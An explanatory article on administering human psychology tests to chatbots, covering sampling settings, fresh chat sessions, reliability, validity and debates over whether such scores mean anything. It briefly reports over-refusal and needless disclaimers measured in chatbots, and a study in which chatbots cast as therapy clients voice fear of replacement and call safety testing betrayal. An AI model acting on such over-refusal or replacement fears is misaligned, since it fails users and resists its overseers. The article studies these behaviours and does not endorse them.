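# Giving chatbots human psychology tests: fresh sessions, prompt framing and what the scores can show

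## How a chatbot is given a human psychology test

Psychologists measure people with standardized tests, which have fixed questions, a scoring manual and published results from earlier test takers. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given many of the same tests to chatbots such as ChatGPT. To make a chatbot, developers train a program called a language model to continue text, then train it further to hold a conversation. Because a chatbot reads and writes ordinary language, an experimenter can paste in a question written for people and score the reply with the test's usual manual.

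*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of giving machines human psychology tests to a program that Evans described in 1964, which could solve parts of intelligence tests. The review covers tests of personality, values, moral judgment, political attitudes, reasoning biases, social skill, language and general cognitive ability. *Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities* (Zhong, Song and Li, 2026) reviews 101 empirical papers on cognition alone. For personality, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes the dominant approach as giving a model a validated human inventory and reporting the trait scores.

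Researchers give chatbots these tests partly for practical reasons. Companies often keep the inner workings of their models secret, so outside researchers can study only the inputs and outputs. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) add in *Machine Psychology* that the output is what users encounter. According to Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, psychological profiles of models are now relevant to how usable people find the models, to safety assessments of their risky or harmful choices, and to research that uses models in place of human participants. Other researchers want to change the profile as well as measure it. *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025) reports a framework for both, which its developers tried on 18 models.

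In all of this work, the chatbot takes the test. Researchers also use language models to assess people and to simulate people with given traits. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) argues that each of these uses needs its own evaluation standards.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the context, meaning all the text it can read at that moment, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ye and colleagues write this as

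$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's numbers, fixed by training. The software picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the computation again.

Besides the question, the context includes the earlier turns of the chat and usually some instructions that the user never sees, which developers call the system prompt. A system prompt can be very short. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used only the line "You are a helpful AI assistant" as the system prompt for one of their models.

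Chance can affect the answer when the software picks the token. Suppose the item is a statement to rate from 1 to 5, and the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "5" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.1. If the software always takes the likeliest token, the same context should yield a 4 every time. If it draws at random according to these probabilities, about four chats in ten will yield something else. The temperature setting, $T$, adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The chance of a 4 rises to about 0.78 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to about 0.47 at $T = 2$. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the likeliest token.

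How much of this an experimenter controls depends on how they access the model. On a chat website, the company chooses the system prompt and the temperature, and it may replace the model between two visits. A programming interface, through which a researcher's own code sends text to the model, usually leaves more of these choices to the researcher. Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations*, used the free version of ChatGPT in January 2023 and again in February, after OpenAI had released a new version. Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website, but ran the openly available LLaMA2 with a temperature of 0.7. Meyer and colleagues, working with 56 models in 2026, set the temperature to zero.

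A score describes a model together with its instructions and settings. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend treating questionnaire results as a property of a model under a particular system prompt.

### Two kinds of test

A performance test has right and wrong answers. The best-known example in this field is the false-belief story, which tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In a typical story, Anna puts her keys in a box and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a cupboard. The test taker must say where Anna will look for her keys when she comes back. The right answer is the box, because Anna doesn't know that Ben moved them. Strachan and colleagues paired such stories with control stories in which the second character moves a different object. A test taker who just names the last place mentioned gets the control wrong too, so the experimenter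 can tell that mistake from a failure to follow Anna's belief.

Some performance tests take free-text answers. In the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, which Elyoseph and colleagues used, the test taker reads 20 short scenes and writes what the people in each would feel. The scale has five levels, with physical sensations at the bottom, single emotions in the middle and blends of several emotions at the top.

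A self-report questionnaire has no right answers. The test taker rates statements about itself, and the scorer averages the ratings. "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and distress. "I keep my cool" counts against it, so the scorer reverses that rating before averaging. Psychologists call such an item reverse-keyed.

The answer "the box" is correct whoever gives it, but a rating of "I worry about things" describes somebody. When a chatbot gives the rating, it is not obvious whom it describes.

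### Constructs, reliability, validity and norms

A construct is the trait or ability that a test is meant to measure, such as extraversion. Psychologists can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from a pattern of answers or behavior. Ye and colleagues use "construct" more cautiously for language models, to mean a systematic pattern in the output, without claiming that there is a psychological state behind it.

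Reliability is how consistent a score stays when someone repeats or rewords the test. If a person scores as highly extraverted on Monday and withdrawn on Friday, the questionnaire has a reliability problem. Psychologists also check whether scores on the items within a test rise and fall together. They often report this as Cronbach's alpha, where values near 1 mean close agreement. The emotional awareness scale has a published alpha of 0.81 in people. When people take a test, psychologists mostly attribute low reliability to the test, because they assume that a person's traits are fairly stable. Ye and colleagues point out that when a chatbot takes the test, the chatbot may be unstable as well.

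Validity is how far evidence supports the meaning that people give to a score. A hiring test has some validity if high scorers later do better at the job. High reliability does not guarantee validity. Meyer and colleagues found that five of their 56 models gave the same number in reply to all 300 personality statements. These answers are extremely consistent, but the neuroticism scale has 33 statements keyed one way and 27 keyed the other, whose answers are flipped before averaging. A model that answers 4 out of 5 throughout therefore averages 3.1, and anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the model had an ordinary temperament.

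Researchers interpret a raw score by comparing it with norms, the results of a large group of people. Elyoseph and colleagues took their norms from an earlier study of 750 French people, in which men averaged 56.21 points on the emotional awareness scale, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 9.70. ChatGPT scored 85 in January 2023, which is $(85 - 56.21)/9.70 \approx 2.97$ standard deviations above the men's average.

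Norms, however, only show how a score compares with people's scores. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a clinical psychologist compared an early ChatGPT's verbal score with the test's human reference sample and judged the chatbot very intelligent by human standards. Yet it failed an obvious riddle. Asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, it replied that it did not have enough context. A person with a top verbal score would almost certainly get that right, which is partly why the score is informative about people.

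### One administration from start to finish

Researchers don't all follow a single protocol. A typical procedure, pieced together from published studies, has seven steps, and each step relies on an assumption.

The experimenter first chooses a test, preferably one with a manual and results from people. According to Ye and colleagues, experimenters commonly keep the original items and just reformat them as prompts. This assumes that the test relates to what it is meant to measure in the same way in chatbots as in people, which psychologists call measurement invariance. It also assumes no contamination, meaning that the model's training data did not include the items or their answers. To guard against contamination, *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* used a test of twelve social situations whose answer key was not public, and Strachan and colleagues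 wrote new items to go alongside the published ones.

The experimenter then opens a new chat, so that earlier questions and answers are no longer in the context. Strachan and colleagues regard each new chat as "a blank slate with a new naive participant". There seems to be no standard for how often to do this. Strachan and colleagues gave all the items of one test in a single chat, Elyoseph and colleagues opened a new chat for each scene, and Meyer and colleagues presented every item of their personality inventory in a fresh context. The experimenter assumes that nothing relevant carries over from one chat to the next and, when several items share a chat, that earlier items do not affect later answers.

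The experimenter puts instructions, called the framing, before the test question. A full framing tells the chatbot to answer as a human would, not to cite references, and to feel free to speculate. An early attempt showed the need for such instructions. Reality Bending's *I got ChatGPT to do a personality test* (2023) reports that ChatGPT often refused to answer when given a questionnaire with its ordinary instructions.

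The three-part wording is itself a composite, and published framings come at it from several sides:

- Elyoseph and colleagues replaced "you" in each scene with "human", on the grounds that ChatGPT cannot have or report emotions of its own.
- The prompt in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) begins "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire" and calls for the first answer that comes to mind.
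- For one of the two tests in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, the researchers followed up each first reply with a request to name the emotion as precisely as possible, and scored only the second reply.
- Meyer and colleagues kept the wording that human participants had seen.

Letting the chatbot speculate makes sense because some test stories leave out information that the right answer depends on, as Strachan and colleagues point out about two of theirs. Banning references is meant to make the chatbot answer the item instead of summarizing the literature about it. Anyone who uses such a framing assumes that it stops a habit, such as refusing or hedging, without changing the trait or ability being tested.

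Then the experimenter pastes in the item and records the reply. People and chatbots usually get the same wording, but the setting may differ. In *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* the human participants worked individually with paper and pencil, while the researchers entered the same Italian stories into ChatGPT's message box one after another. They were assuming that the same wording gave people and ChatGPT the same task.

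Researchers score a chatbot's answers using the test's manual for people. Ratings need only arithmetic, but free text takes judgment. In the Italian study, three researchers coded the answers independently, then discussed every disagreement until they all agreed. Using the human manual assumes that whatever earns a person points is evidence of the same ability in a chatbot. One reason to doubt this is that chatbots rarely give brief answers, and longer answers may earn more points. The psychologist who gave ChatGPT the intelligence test had once scored lower than it did, and attributed this mainly to giving very brief answers that lacked detail. Scorers also need a rule for replies they cannot score. When LLaMA2 only repeated the question, Strachan and colleagues generated a new reply and scored that instead.

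Because answers vary, most experimenters repeat the test, counting each administration as one run. Strachan and colleagues collected 15 runs of each test from each model. The study of social situations collected ten from each of five chatbots, in randomized form. Elyoseph and colleagues repeated their test after a month, and the total score rose from 85 to 98 out of 100; a third run five days later gave 96. How to count the runs in the analysis is less clear. Strachan and colleagues treated each chat as an independent observation, much like one participant, and that assumption affects every significance test that follows. Meyer and colleagues counted each model as a single respondent.

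The last step is to compare the chatbot's scores with those of people, using either new or existing human data. Strachan and colleagues recruited 250 people online for their main set of tests, about 50 per test, and reported that GPT-4 scored above them on irony, hints and a set of stories about puzzling social behavior, but below them on recognizing a faux pas. *The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT* (2024) compared ChatGPT's result on each of 44 scales with existing norms from at least 100 people. Meyer and colleagues had an archive of 20,993 respondents for their personality inventory. A larger sample gives a more precise human average, but it doesn't support the assumption that a difference in scores reflects a difference in the trait or ability the test is meant to measure. Using the score to predict how the chatbot will behave in use also assumes that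 its answers on a test match what it does elsewhere.

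## Three views on using human tests

Researchers who know about these assumptions disagree about what to do. Some would keep giving human tests to chatbots, as long as the experimenter adds proper controls. Others would not interpret the scores until they had found out whether the test works on language models at all. A third group would stop using human tests and write new ones for machines. These positions overlap more than you would expect from their slogans, and how much they differ depends a good deal on whether the test is a false-belief story or a personality questionnaire.

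### Use the tests as controlled experiments

Hagendorff and colleagues call their approach machine psychology. They treat a language model as a black box, varying the input, recording the output, and inferring from the relation between the two how the model reaches its answers. They think a model's behavior is often too complex to predict from current knowledge of its internal workings, though they don't object to interpretability, the study of those workings. Many interesting behaviors also appear only in very large models, and behavioral experiments work as well on a large model as on a small one.

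They are more critical of relying on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare and improve models. Traditionally, developers trained a model on one part of a dataset and tested it on the rest. Models now learn from much of the internet, so it is hard to keep test data out of their training. Developers also never set out to train some of the abilities that interest researchers most, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

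A benchmark score also gives little information about how a model got its answers. Suppose a model solves 75 percent of a set of logic problems, including 95 percent of those with a believable conclusion and 55 percent of the rest. The overall score doesn't show that difference. In 2022, Dasgupta and colleagues found that the models they tested, like people, reasoned more accurately about familiar, believable situations than about unfamiliar or abstract ones. A researcher who knows this pattern can predict where a model is likely to fail.

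Experimenters in this tradition predict that a model should show behavior Y if it has ability X, and behavior Z if it lacks X. Y may have another cause, so the experimenter needs a control to rule that out. In the false-belief story, the version where Ben moves a different object is such a control. The absence of Y is harder to interpret. People who can add still make mistakes on easy sums, so psychologists distinguish performance (what someone does on one occasion) from competence (what they are able to do). Hagendorff and colleagues think the same caution applies to language models.

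They are much less keen on self-report because the answers depend so heavily on the prompt. They would still use questionnaires to find out how a model answers by default and how much a prompt can change its answers.

Much of the practical advice from Hagendorff and colleagues concerns the wording of prompts. To guard against contamination, they suggest keeping an item's structure but changing its wording, characters, order and actions, or having a program generate new items. They would write many versions of each item, because a small change in wording can change the answer and a handful of prompts may work by chance. They would also shuffle the answer options so that every order occurs, because a model that tends to pick the last option would otherwise appear to have an opinion.

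Other recommendations are meant to bring out a model's best performance. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved reasoning in the models of the time, and taking the majority answer from several such attempts could improve it further. Many newer chatbots reason at length without the instruction. Including solved examples or asking the model to criticize its own answer can also help. An experimenter who leaves all of this out may underestimate the model. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that an addition that helps on one kind of task may not help on another, which makes the model's behavior harder to understand systematically.

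They suggest comparing several scoring methods, in case the result depends on the method. Forcing short answers makes scoring easier but leaves the model no room to reason, so the experimenter can let it write at length and put the final answer after a fixed marker. A fixed random seed makes a run repeatable, but a researcher might pick a favorable seed, even unintentionally, so they also see value in reporting averages.

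Even a well-controlled experiment leaves open whether anyone should say that a model "reasons" or has a "theory of mind". Hagendorff and colleagues borrow a distinction from ethnography between thin descriptions, which refer only to a model's internal representations, and thick descriptions, which add psychological terms. They defend thick descriptions because psychological terms help explain behavior that nobody can yet explain from the internals. They point out that people also describe one another in mental terms, even though those terms do not match up with specific sets of neurons.

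Some researchers who study agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions, have also recently argued for behavioral experiments in general. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Anyone who records only the discount will rate them equally. The paper also cites a robotics study in which a simple oscillator that ignored the robot's sensors did about as well on the usual benchmarks as controllers that had learned to move. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse, while the oscillator kept working.

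But these allies also want researchers to study what happens inside the model. Cherep and colleagues conclude from the history of behaviorism that looking only at inputs and outputs limits what researchers can understand. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) recommends combining behavioral experiments with interpretability, to connect what a model does with the mechanisms behind it.

### Re-validate before interpreting

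In 2023, Kosinski gave GPT-4 a theory-of-mind test and argued from the results that the ability to ascribe mental states emerges once models are large enough. Ullman made trivial changes to the items and got the opposite result. In *Is Machine Psychology here?* (2024), Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues attribute this conflict to the field's lack of standards.

Löhn and colleagues reviewed two sets of psychologists' standards for testing people, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* and the *International Guidelines for Test Use*. They adapted the requirements that still make sense when the test taker is a machine, which excludes rules about the test taker's privacy, for example. This left seven requirements, which they used to grade 25 studies from June 2022 to September 2023. The studies gave models 34 tests of 12 constructs.

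| Requirement | What researchers should show | What the 25 studies did |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Scores stay stable over repeated runs and rewordings | 12 investigated it, 7 only discussed it, 6 did not mention it |
| Validity | Evidence supports the intended meaning of the score | 7 investigated it, 13 only discussed it, 5 did not mention it |
| Suitability for the test taker | The format fits what the model can read and write | All 25 chose a workable format |
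| Non-disclosure of test materials | The training data do not contain the items | 9 reworded items or wrote new ones, 7 only discussed the problem, 9 did not mention it |
| Validity for all models | The test works for every model in a comparison | 1 of the 10 studies that compared models examined this thoroughly |
| Validity of translations | Each language version works | 1 of the 2 studies with several languages used validated translations |
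| Transparent test use | Others can repeat the whole procedure | 2 fully met the requirement |

No study met all the requirements that applied to it, even though the grading was lenient. Any one piece of supporting evidence earned the top mark for reliability or validity. The studies most often lacked evidence of validity, checks for contamination and reproducible procedures. Most did report their settings or code. They usually fell short on transparency because they tested companies' proprietary models, and nobody could guarantee that the same version would stay available.

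The studies also tested a narrow range of models. Twenty of the 25 used GPT-3 or a later version, and 17 of those tested no other model, so the literature in 2023 was mostly about one company's products. Later studies have covered many more models, but the tests' validity is still in doubt. Meyer and colleagues, for instance, attribute most of the differences among their 56 models' personality scores to a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale.

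Reliability can be deceptively easy to achieve. At a temperature of zero, a model may give identical answers every time, but Löhn and colleagues point out that this shows only a small part of its behavior, and they ask for reworded versions of the test as well. Validity is harder to establish. Researchers can check whether the items cover the construct and group together as the theory predicts, and whether scores relate to other measures as they should. With people, they can also ask test takers how they arrived at their answers, or track their eye movements. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for chatbots, which may arrive at answers in a completely different way from people. Until researchers resolve these questions, Löhn and colleagues advise against comparing human scores with those of language models.

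Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, adds that a study needs both a validated test and an experiment that can show what caused what. Lin first illustrates the measurement problem with GPT models that were given moral dilemmas and seemed to prefer saving more lives, and saving humans over animals. When Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed.

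Unreliable scores also limit what later research can find. The correlation that a researcher observes between a test and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \leq \sqrt{r_{\text{reliability}}}$$

A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most about 0.63 with a model's behavior, even if the researcher measures the behavior without error.

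The causal problem remains even when the measure is good. Gui and Toubia (2023) used a language model to simulate demand for a product at different prices. As the price went up, the simulated chance of a purchase at first rose, which is implausible. Apparently, the model filled in unstated background. When told that a product costs \$8 instead of \$5, it answered as if competitors' prices had changed too. The experimenters had in effect changed several things when they meant to change only the price. Lin wants both kinds of check because, in a study of a chatbot, the same reply is often both the measurement and the experiment's result.

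Lin argues that the evidence researchers need depends on the claim they make. A researcher who uses a model to classify text may need only accuracy and reliability. One who describes the model in psychological terms has to show that the scores support those terms. A researcher who uses a model as a stand-in for people must also match its answers to data from a specific human population, and one who uses it to explain human thinking needs evidence about its internal processes as well. Lin warns that researchers who skip these steps may end up with "measurement phantoms", statistical regularities that they mistake for psychological traits.

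Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes six stages: choose the type of claim, validate the test, design the experiment, run and document it, analyze the data, and limit the conclusions to what the data support. When adapting a human scale, researchers should keep the construct's role in the theory but remove anything that presupposes a body or a life history. They should use concrete scenarios rather than abstract self-description, and should not reuse well-known items verbatim. Lin also recommends cautious names for the adapted constructs. "Conscientiousness" in a chatbot can't mean effortful self-discipline, so a researcher might measure how systematically the model organizes its responses and call the result a "response-organization tendency".

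Lin illustrates the procedure with "selfhood". One item describes a user who writes "Tell me about quantum entanglement", which could refer to physics, a metaphor or a film. The model chooses among four responses, such as picking one meaning or asking the user which one they want. The researcher repeats the test in separate sessions and with different wording. If the choices stay the same, Lin would report "self-referential response consistency" and make no claim about a self. Lin reports no data for this test, so the example doesn't yet show that the procedure yields a useful measure.

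### Stop using human tests

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a different paper for the same conference, begins with a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm. A reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead, because a robot has no pulse. Sühr and colleagues think a chatbot's score on a human test of personality or intelligence may be just as misleading.

Their argument rests on how psychologists develop a test. For a personality questionnaire, they start from regularities in people's behavior and propose a few traits that would account for them. They write items that should reflect those traits and give them to a sample of the intended population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. From the answers they estimate how closely each item follows each trait, then revise the items and try again. They can use the scores to describe or predict people from that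 population only after this calibration. Calibration limits a test's use even among humans. For example, nobody would use the SAT, a college admission test for older teenagers, to assess young children.

Giving a language model a test designed for people can go wrong in two ways. The first is what Sühr and colleagues call population mismatch. The test makers calibrated the items on people, so even if a model had the trait, its answers might not reflect it in the same way. When Sühr and colleagues checked, an item that reflects open-mindedness in people was only weakly related to that trait in GPT-4's answers. This problem might be fixable, just as an engineer could recalibrate a monitor designed for adults that misreads a hummingbird's pulse. The second is construct mismatch, in which the trait itself doesn't carry over to the model because psychologists derived it from the behavior of beings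 with bodies and social lives. Recalibrating the test wouldn't help in that case, just as recalibrating the monitor wouldn't help it read a robot arm, which has no pulse.

Sühr and colleagues also complain that studies of chatbot personality rarely test claims in a way that could prove them wrong. They borrow the psychologist Paul Meehl's idea that a good theory should face "grave danger" of refutation. Suppose a study finds that a model's average personality scores are close to people's. A model that always gives the same answer can also score in the human range, because some items are reverse-keyed and the human averages in one reference sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the model's averages were far from the human ones, the researchers could say that it has a different personality, so neither result would count against the claim that it has one.

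Benchmarks face the same objection when people treat them as measures of intelligence. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law can raise a model's average more than extra training in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues argue that it would be absurd to say the law training had increased the model's general intelligence. A new benchmark's agreement with older ones doesn't do much to show that it measures intelligence either, since all of them might reflect how much computation went into training. Sühr and colleagues do not object to using benchmarks to rank models.

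Sühr and colleagues also worry that news of a model passing the bar exam may encourage the public to trust it with legal work. They mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The incident shows that lawyers can trust these systems too much, although the researchers don't show that exam scores were the reason.

The proposed alternative to human tests is so far a research program, with no finished test. Researchers would look for the dimensions along which language models differ. Anxiety and trust might turn out to be meaningless for models, and some dimensions that matter for models might not apply to people. Before calibrating a test, researchers would have to decide what counts as one test taker and what would make a sample of models representative. They could also use methods that psychologists lack, such as repeating an item with the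 answer options in a new order, or training every model on the test task before comparing them so that none is better prepared.

### How the positions answer one another

The word "Stop" is stronger than the argument of Sühr and colleagues requires. They say that interpreting a language model's scores as human traits is unwarranted unless researchers re-validate the construct and the measurement for language models. This is close to the request by Löhn and colleagues that researchers redefine psychological constructs for language models. In practice, the two groups differ mostly on whether to start with the human test or with the behavior of models.

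Both camps can point to a problem with the advice to write new items. Rewording an item may keep a model from reproducing a remembered answer, but the evidence for a human test's validity comes from the original wording. Löhn and colleagues therefore want researchers to validate every change. Nine studies in their review changed the items, but only one, by Coda-Forno and colleagues, gave evidence that the new version still worked. In that study, answers to the old and new items correlated, and the final scores did not differ significantly. That result is still hard to interpret, because a model might answer close paraphrases using the same memorized text as the originals.

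Machine psychologists can reasonably reply that some tests don't need human norms because they compare two conditions within one model. If a model solves fewer logic problems when the conclusions are unbelievable, that is a finding about the model whether or not its "reasoning" is the same thing as a person's. The calibration objection matters once the researcher compares the score with people's or explains it by a human trait. This defense works for a false-belief story with a good control but is weak for a personality questionnaire whose score means something only as a measure of a trait, and Hagendorff and colleagues themselves distrust questionnaires.

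In reply to the case for abandoning human constructs, Lin argues that when a model's questionnaire answers don't group into the expected traits, the traits may be absent or the questionnaire may be the wrong method. Some researchers have kept human constructs and changed the method, with better results. One team inferred models' values from free text and largely recovered the structure that a theory of human values predicts. Another adapted a word-association test and found correlations above 0.85 between its scores and the sentiment of text that the models wrote. Sentiment is much narrower than personality, so this second result shows that changing the method can help, but it doesn't show that models have human traits.

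Re-validation is difficult in practice because it requires a population to test, and it is unclear what that population would be for chatbots. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from very few base models. New versions also keep appearing, and Lin concedes that a test validated on one version may not be valid for the next. Tests written specially for machines would have the same problem, which Sühr and colleagues list as unsolved.

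Replacing human traits with new constructs also doesn't guarantee a better test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tried a questionnaire about things that chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The answers formed five consistent scales, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behavior was only 0.09. The questionnaire still had the models rate themselves, so the result is stronger evidence against self-report than against machine-specific tests in general.

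### The questions that divide them

Most of the disagreement comes down to eight questions about the procedure and its results:

- Does a new chat give the experimenter a fresh test taker? Lin would run a whole test in one session and start another for each repetition, whereas Sühr and colleagues kept each earlier answer in the context as GPT-4 worked through their questionnaire.
- What do repeated runs count as? Sühr and colleagues treated 100 runs of GPT-4 as a population for the sake of their example, though they call that choice disputable. Lin objects to analyzing one model's replies as if they came from independent participants.
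- Does framing reveal a tendency or create one? Hagendorff and colleagues recommend prompts that bring out a model's abilities, and Lin warns that a prompt can be so specific that it measures only how well the model follows instructions.
- If a chatbot answers correctly only after the experimenter has invited it to speculate, did it have the ability all along? The answer depends on how far one accepts the distinction between performance and competence for machines.
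- Must people and chatbots take the test under equal conditions? Step-by-step prompts and solved examples may be fair ways to find out what a model can do, but they complicate any comparison with people who had no such help.
- How much does prior exposure to the items matter, and does rewording them solve the problem or produce a new test that nobody has validated?
- Does a score mean the same thing for a chatbot as for a person? Sühr and colleagues require evidence of this before anyone interprets the score as a human trait, while Hagendorff and colleagues accept psychological terms where they help to explain behavior.
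- Does a score predict what the chatbot does outside the test? For a controlled experiment, the answers are already a sample of behavior, though perhaps a narrow one. A self-report questionnaire has to show a connection with behavior that nobody can take for granted.

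## What starting a new chat does and does not remove

A chatbot can follow a conversation because its software sends the model the transcript again with every new message. Starting a new chat removes the earlier questions and answers from that transcript but does not change the model itself.

Write $I$ for the instructions, $q_k$ for the $k$-th test item and $a_k$ for the answer to it. Within one chat, the software draws the $k$-th answer from

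$$P(a_k \mid I, q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_{k-1}, a_{k-1}, q_k)$$

If the experimenter opens a new chat for every item, the software draws it from

$$P(a_k \mid I, q_k)$$

The two expressions are equal for the first item, because no chat has any history at that point. They can differ from the second item on, and only an experiment can show by how much.

Strachan and colleagues had to feed the earlier turns of a session back to LLaMA2 themselves, using a software library called LangChain. They left this step out of a later experiment, so the model answered every item as if it were the first.

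### How much to put in one chat

An experimenter can start a new chat after a whole battery of tests, after each test or after each item. With one chat for the battery, a questionnaire about worry may affect the answers to a later personality inventory. With one chat per test, only items from the same test can affect one another. With one chat per item, nothing carries over from the rest of the test except any information about it in the instructions.

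In their main experiment, Strachan and colleagues started a new chat after each test. They ran each of the five tests in 15 chats, for a total of 75 chats per model. Each chat had between 7 and 16 items, and a test's items always came in the same order. Whether 15 of these chats, or "naive participants", should count as 15 people in the statistics is a separate problem.

An item's position in such a chat can affect how well a model does on it. On the irony test, GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on the early stories than on the later ones. The fixed order also complicates the check for contamination. The researchers' new items always came last, when the context already held as many as ten similar stories and the model's answers to them. If a model improves as the chat goes on, the improvement could hide a drop caused by unfamiliar material.

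In a later control experiment, the researchers started a new chat for every item. They had written six stories with three endings each. In one, a shy boy who used to write poetry has grown into a confident man, and at a school reunion he meets a woman from his old English class. She says she hopes the awkward poet isn't coming, asks where the bar is, or asks whether he still writes poetry. The model had to judge whether she knew who he was. A model that had just read one ending could easily compare it with the next, so the researchers ran each of the 18 items 15 times, in a new chat each time, for 270 chats per model. Likewise, they recruited 900 people to answer one item each.

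### Earlier answers affect later ones

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave a 120-item personality questionnaire to seven models released between 2022 and 2024. They ran it three times with a new context for each item and three times with all the items in one conversation. In each condition, they counted the items on which all three answers matched.

Most models were more consistent when they could see their earlier answers. For GPT-4-Turbo, the three runs agreed on 84 percent of items without the history and 92.5 percent with it. When the researchers listed the answer options in a different order in each run, agreement was 45 percent without the history and 91 percent with it. In one exception, when the wording of the instructions varied, GPT-4-Turbo's agreement fell from 52.5 percent without the history to 32.5 percent with it.

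Some of the added consistency in longer conversations probably comes from a model continuing its own pattern of answers rather than from a steadier personality. Sandhan and colleagues also edited the transcript, replacing every earlier answer with "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate". The models had originally picked that option for only two or three of the 120 items. After the edit, the two GPT models picked it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B picked it every time. A few chance answers at the start of a conversation could therefore influence the rest.

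The researchers take the GPT models' partial resistance as a sign of an intrinsic personality. It could also mean that those models give more weight to the current statement than to a run of identical answers, which would not require a personality.

Keeping the history also changed the trait scores, most of all in the two GPT models, so an experimenter has to choose between two profiles. For an outside standard, Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 well-known fictional characters whose personalities human annotators had rated. Keeping the history reduced the average error slightly, from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo. Random answers gave an error of 8.21. But this test measured how accurately the models played characters, not their default answers.

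In a larger experiment on open models, the effect of including earlier turns depended on model size. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, used two questionnaires with 71 statements in all and prepared 100 rewordings of each statement. They measured how much a model's rating of a statement varied between runs. Including the earlier turns greatly increased this variation in 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), but reduced it in the four larger models. An earlier workshop paper, *Personality at Scale* by Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024), reported that history generally made answers less stable, but made them more stable in large models that received one question at a time.

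This fits the other study reasonably well, since Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model there, also gained least from the history. But history wasn't the only difference between the two versions, because the one without it repeated the full instructions before every statement, while later turns of the long chat used a shorter reminder. Four large models are also a small sample for a rule about size.

Tosato and colleagues also shuffled the statements into 250 random orders, with the temperature at zero and the earlier turns left in the context. If each statement had been given in a new chat, the order would not have affected the model's input. The variation across orders is therefore carry-over from earlier turns, apart from any small irregularities in the computation. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation across orders was above 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

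A model can easily copy a rating from one item to the next. Open answers give it more room, and starting a new chat made less difference to them overall. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026) addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. The chatbots described their training as a chaotic childhood and safety tests as betrayal. To test whether this story built up over a conversation, the researchers ran 200 sessions, half as one continuous chat each and half with a new chat for every question. They coded the answers for eleven recurring themes, such as shame and fear of replacement, without seeing which condition each answer came from.

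Continuous sessions contained only slightly more of these themes on average, by 0.13 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). But the number of themes per answer rose by 0.044 with each question in continuous sessions and fell by 0.037 in the series of new chats. An answer in a new chat can't depend on earlier questions, so the fall must come from later questions being less likely to prompt such themes. Compared with that baseline, the conversation history added about 0.08 themes per answer with each further question. The effect also differed between chatbots, and Grok accounted for much of that difference.

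Both kinds of session began with an average of 2.33 themes in the first answer, which Khadangi and colleagues treat as further evidence that the story doesn't depend on the history. But the first answer has the same context in both conditions, so the two averages had to agree, give or take chance. The level itself is more informative, because it shows that the instructions and a single question were enough to produce the themes. An experimenter who repeats those instructions in every new chat can expect to see the themes every time.

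Telling a chatbot to disregard its earlier self-descriptions is a poor substitute for starting a new chat. In another experiment, the researchers left the transcript in place but told the chatbot after the fifth question not to treat those descriptions as memories. The number of themes per answer fell by 0.67, mostly because of Gemini, but the themes did not disappear. When the researchers contradicted the story outright, they detected no fall.

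### Distressing text and long conversations

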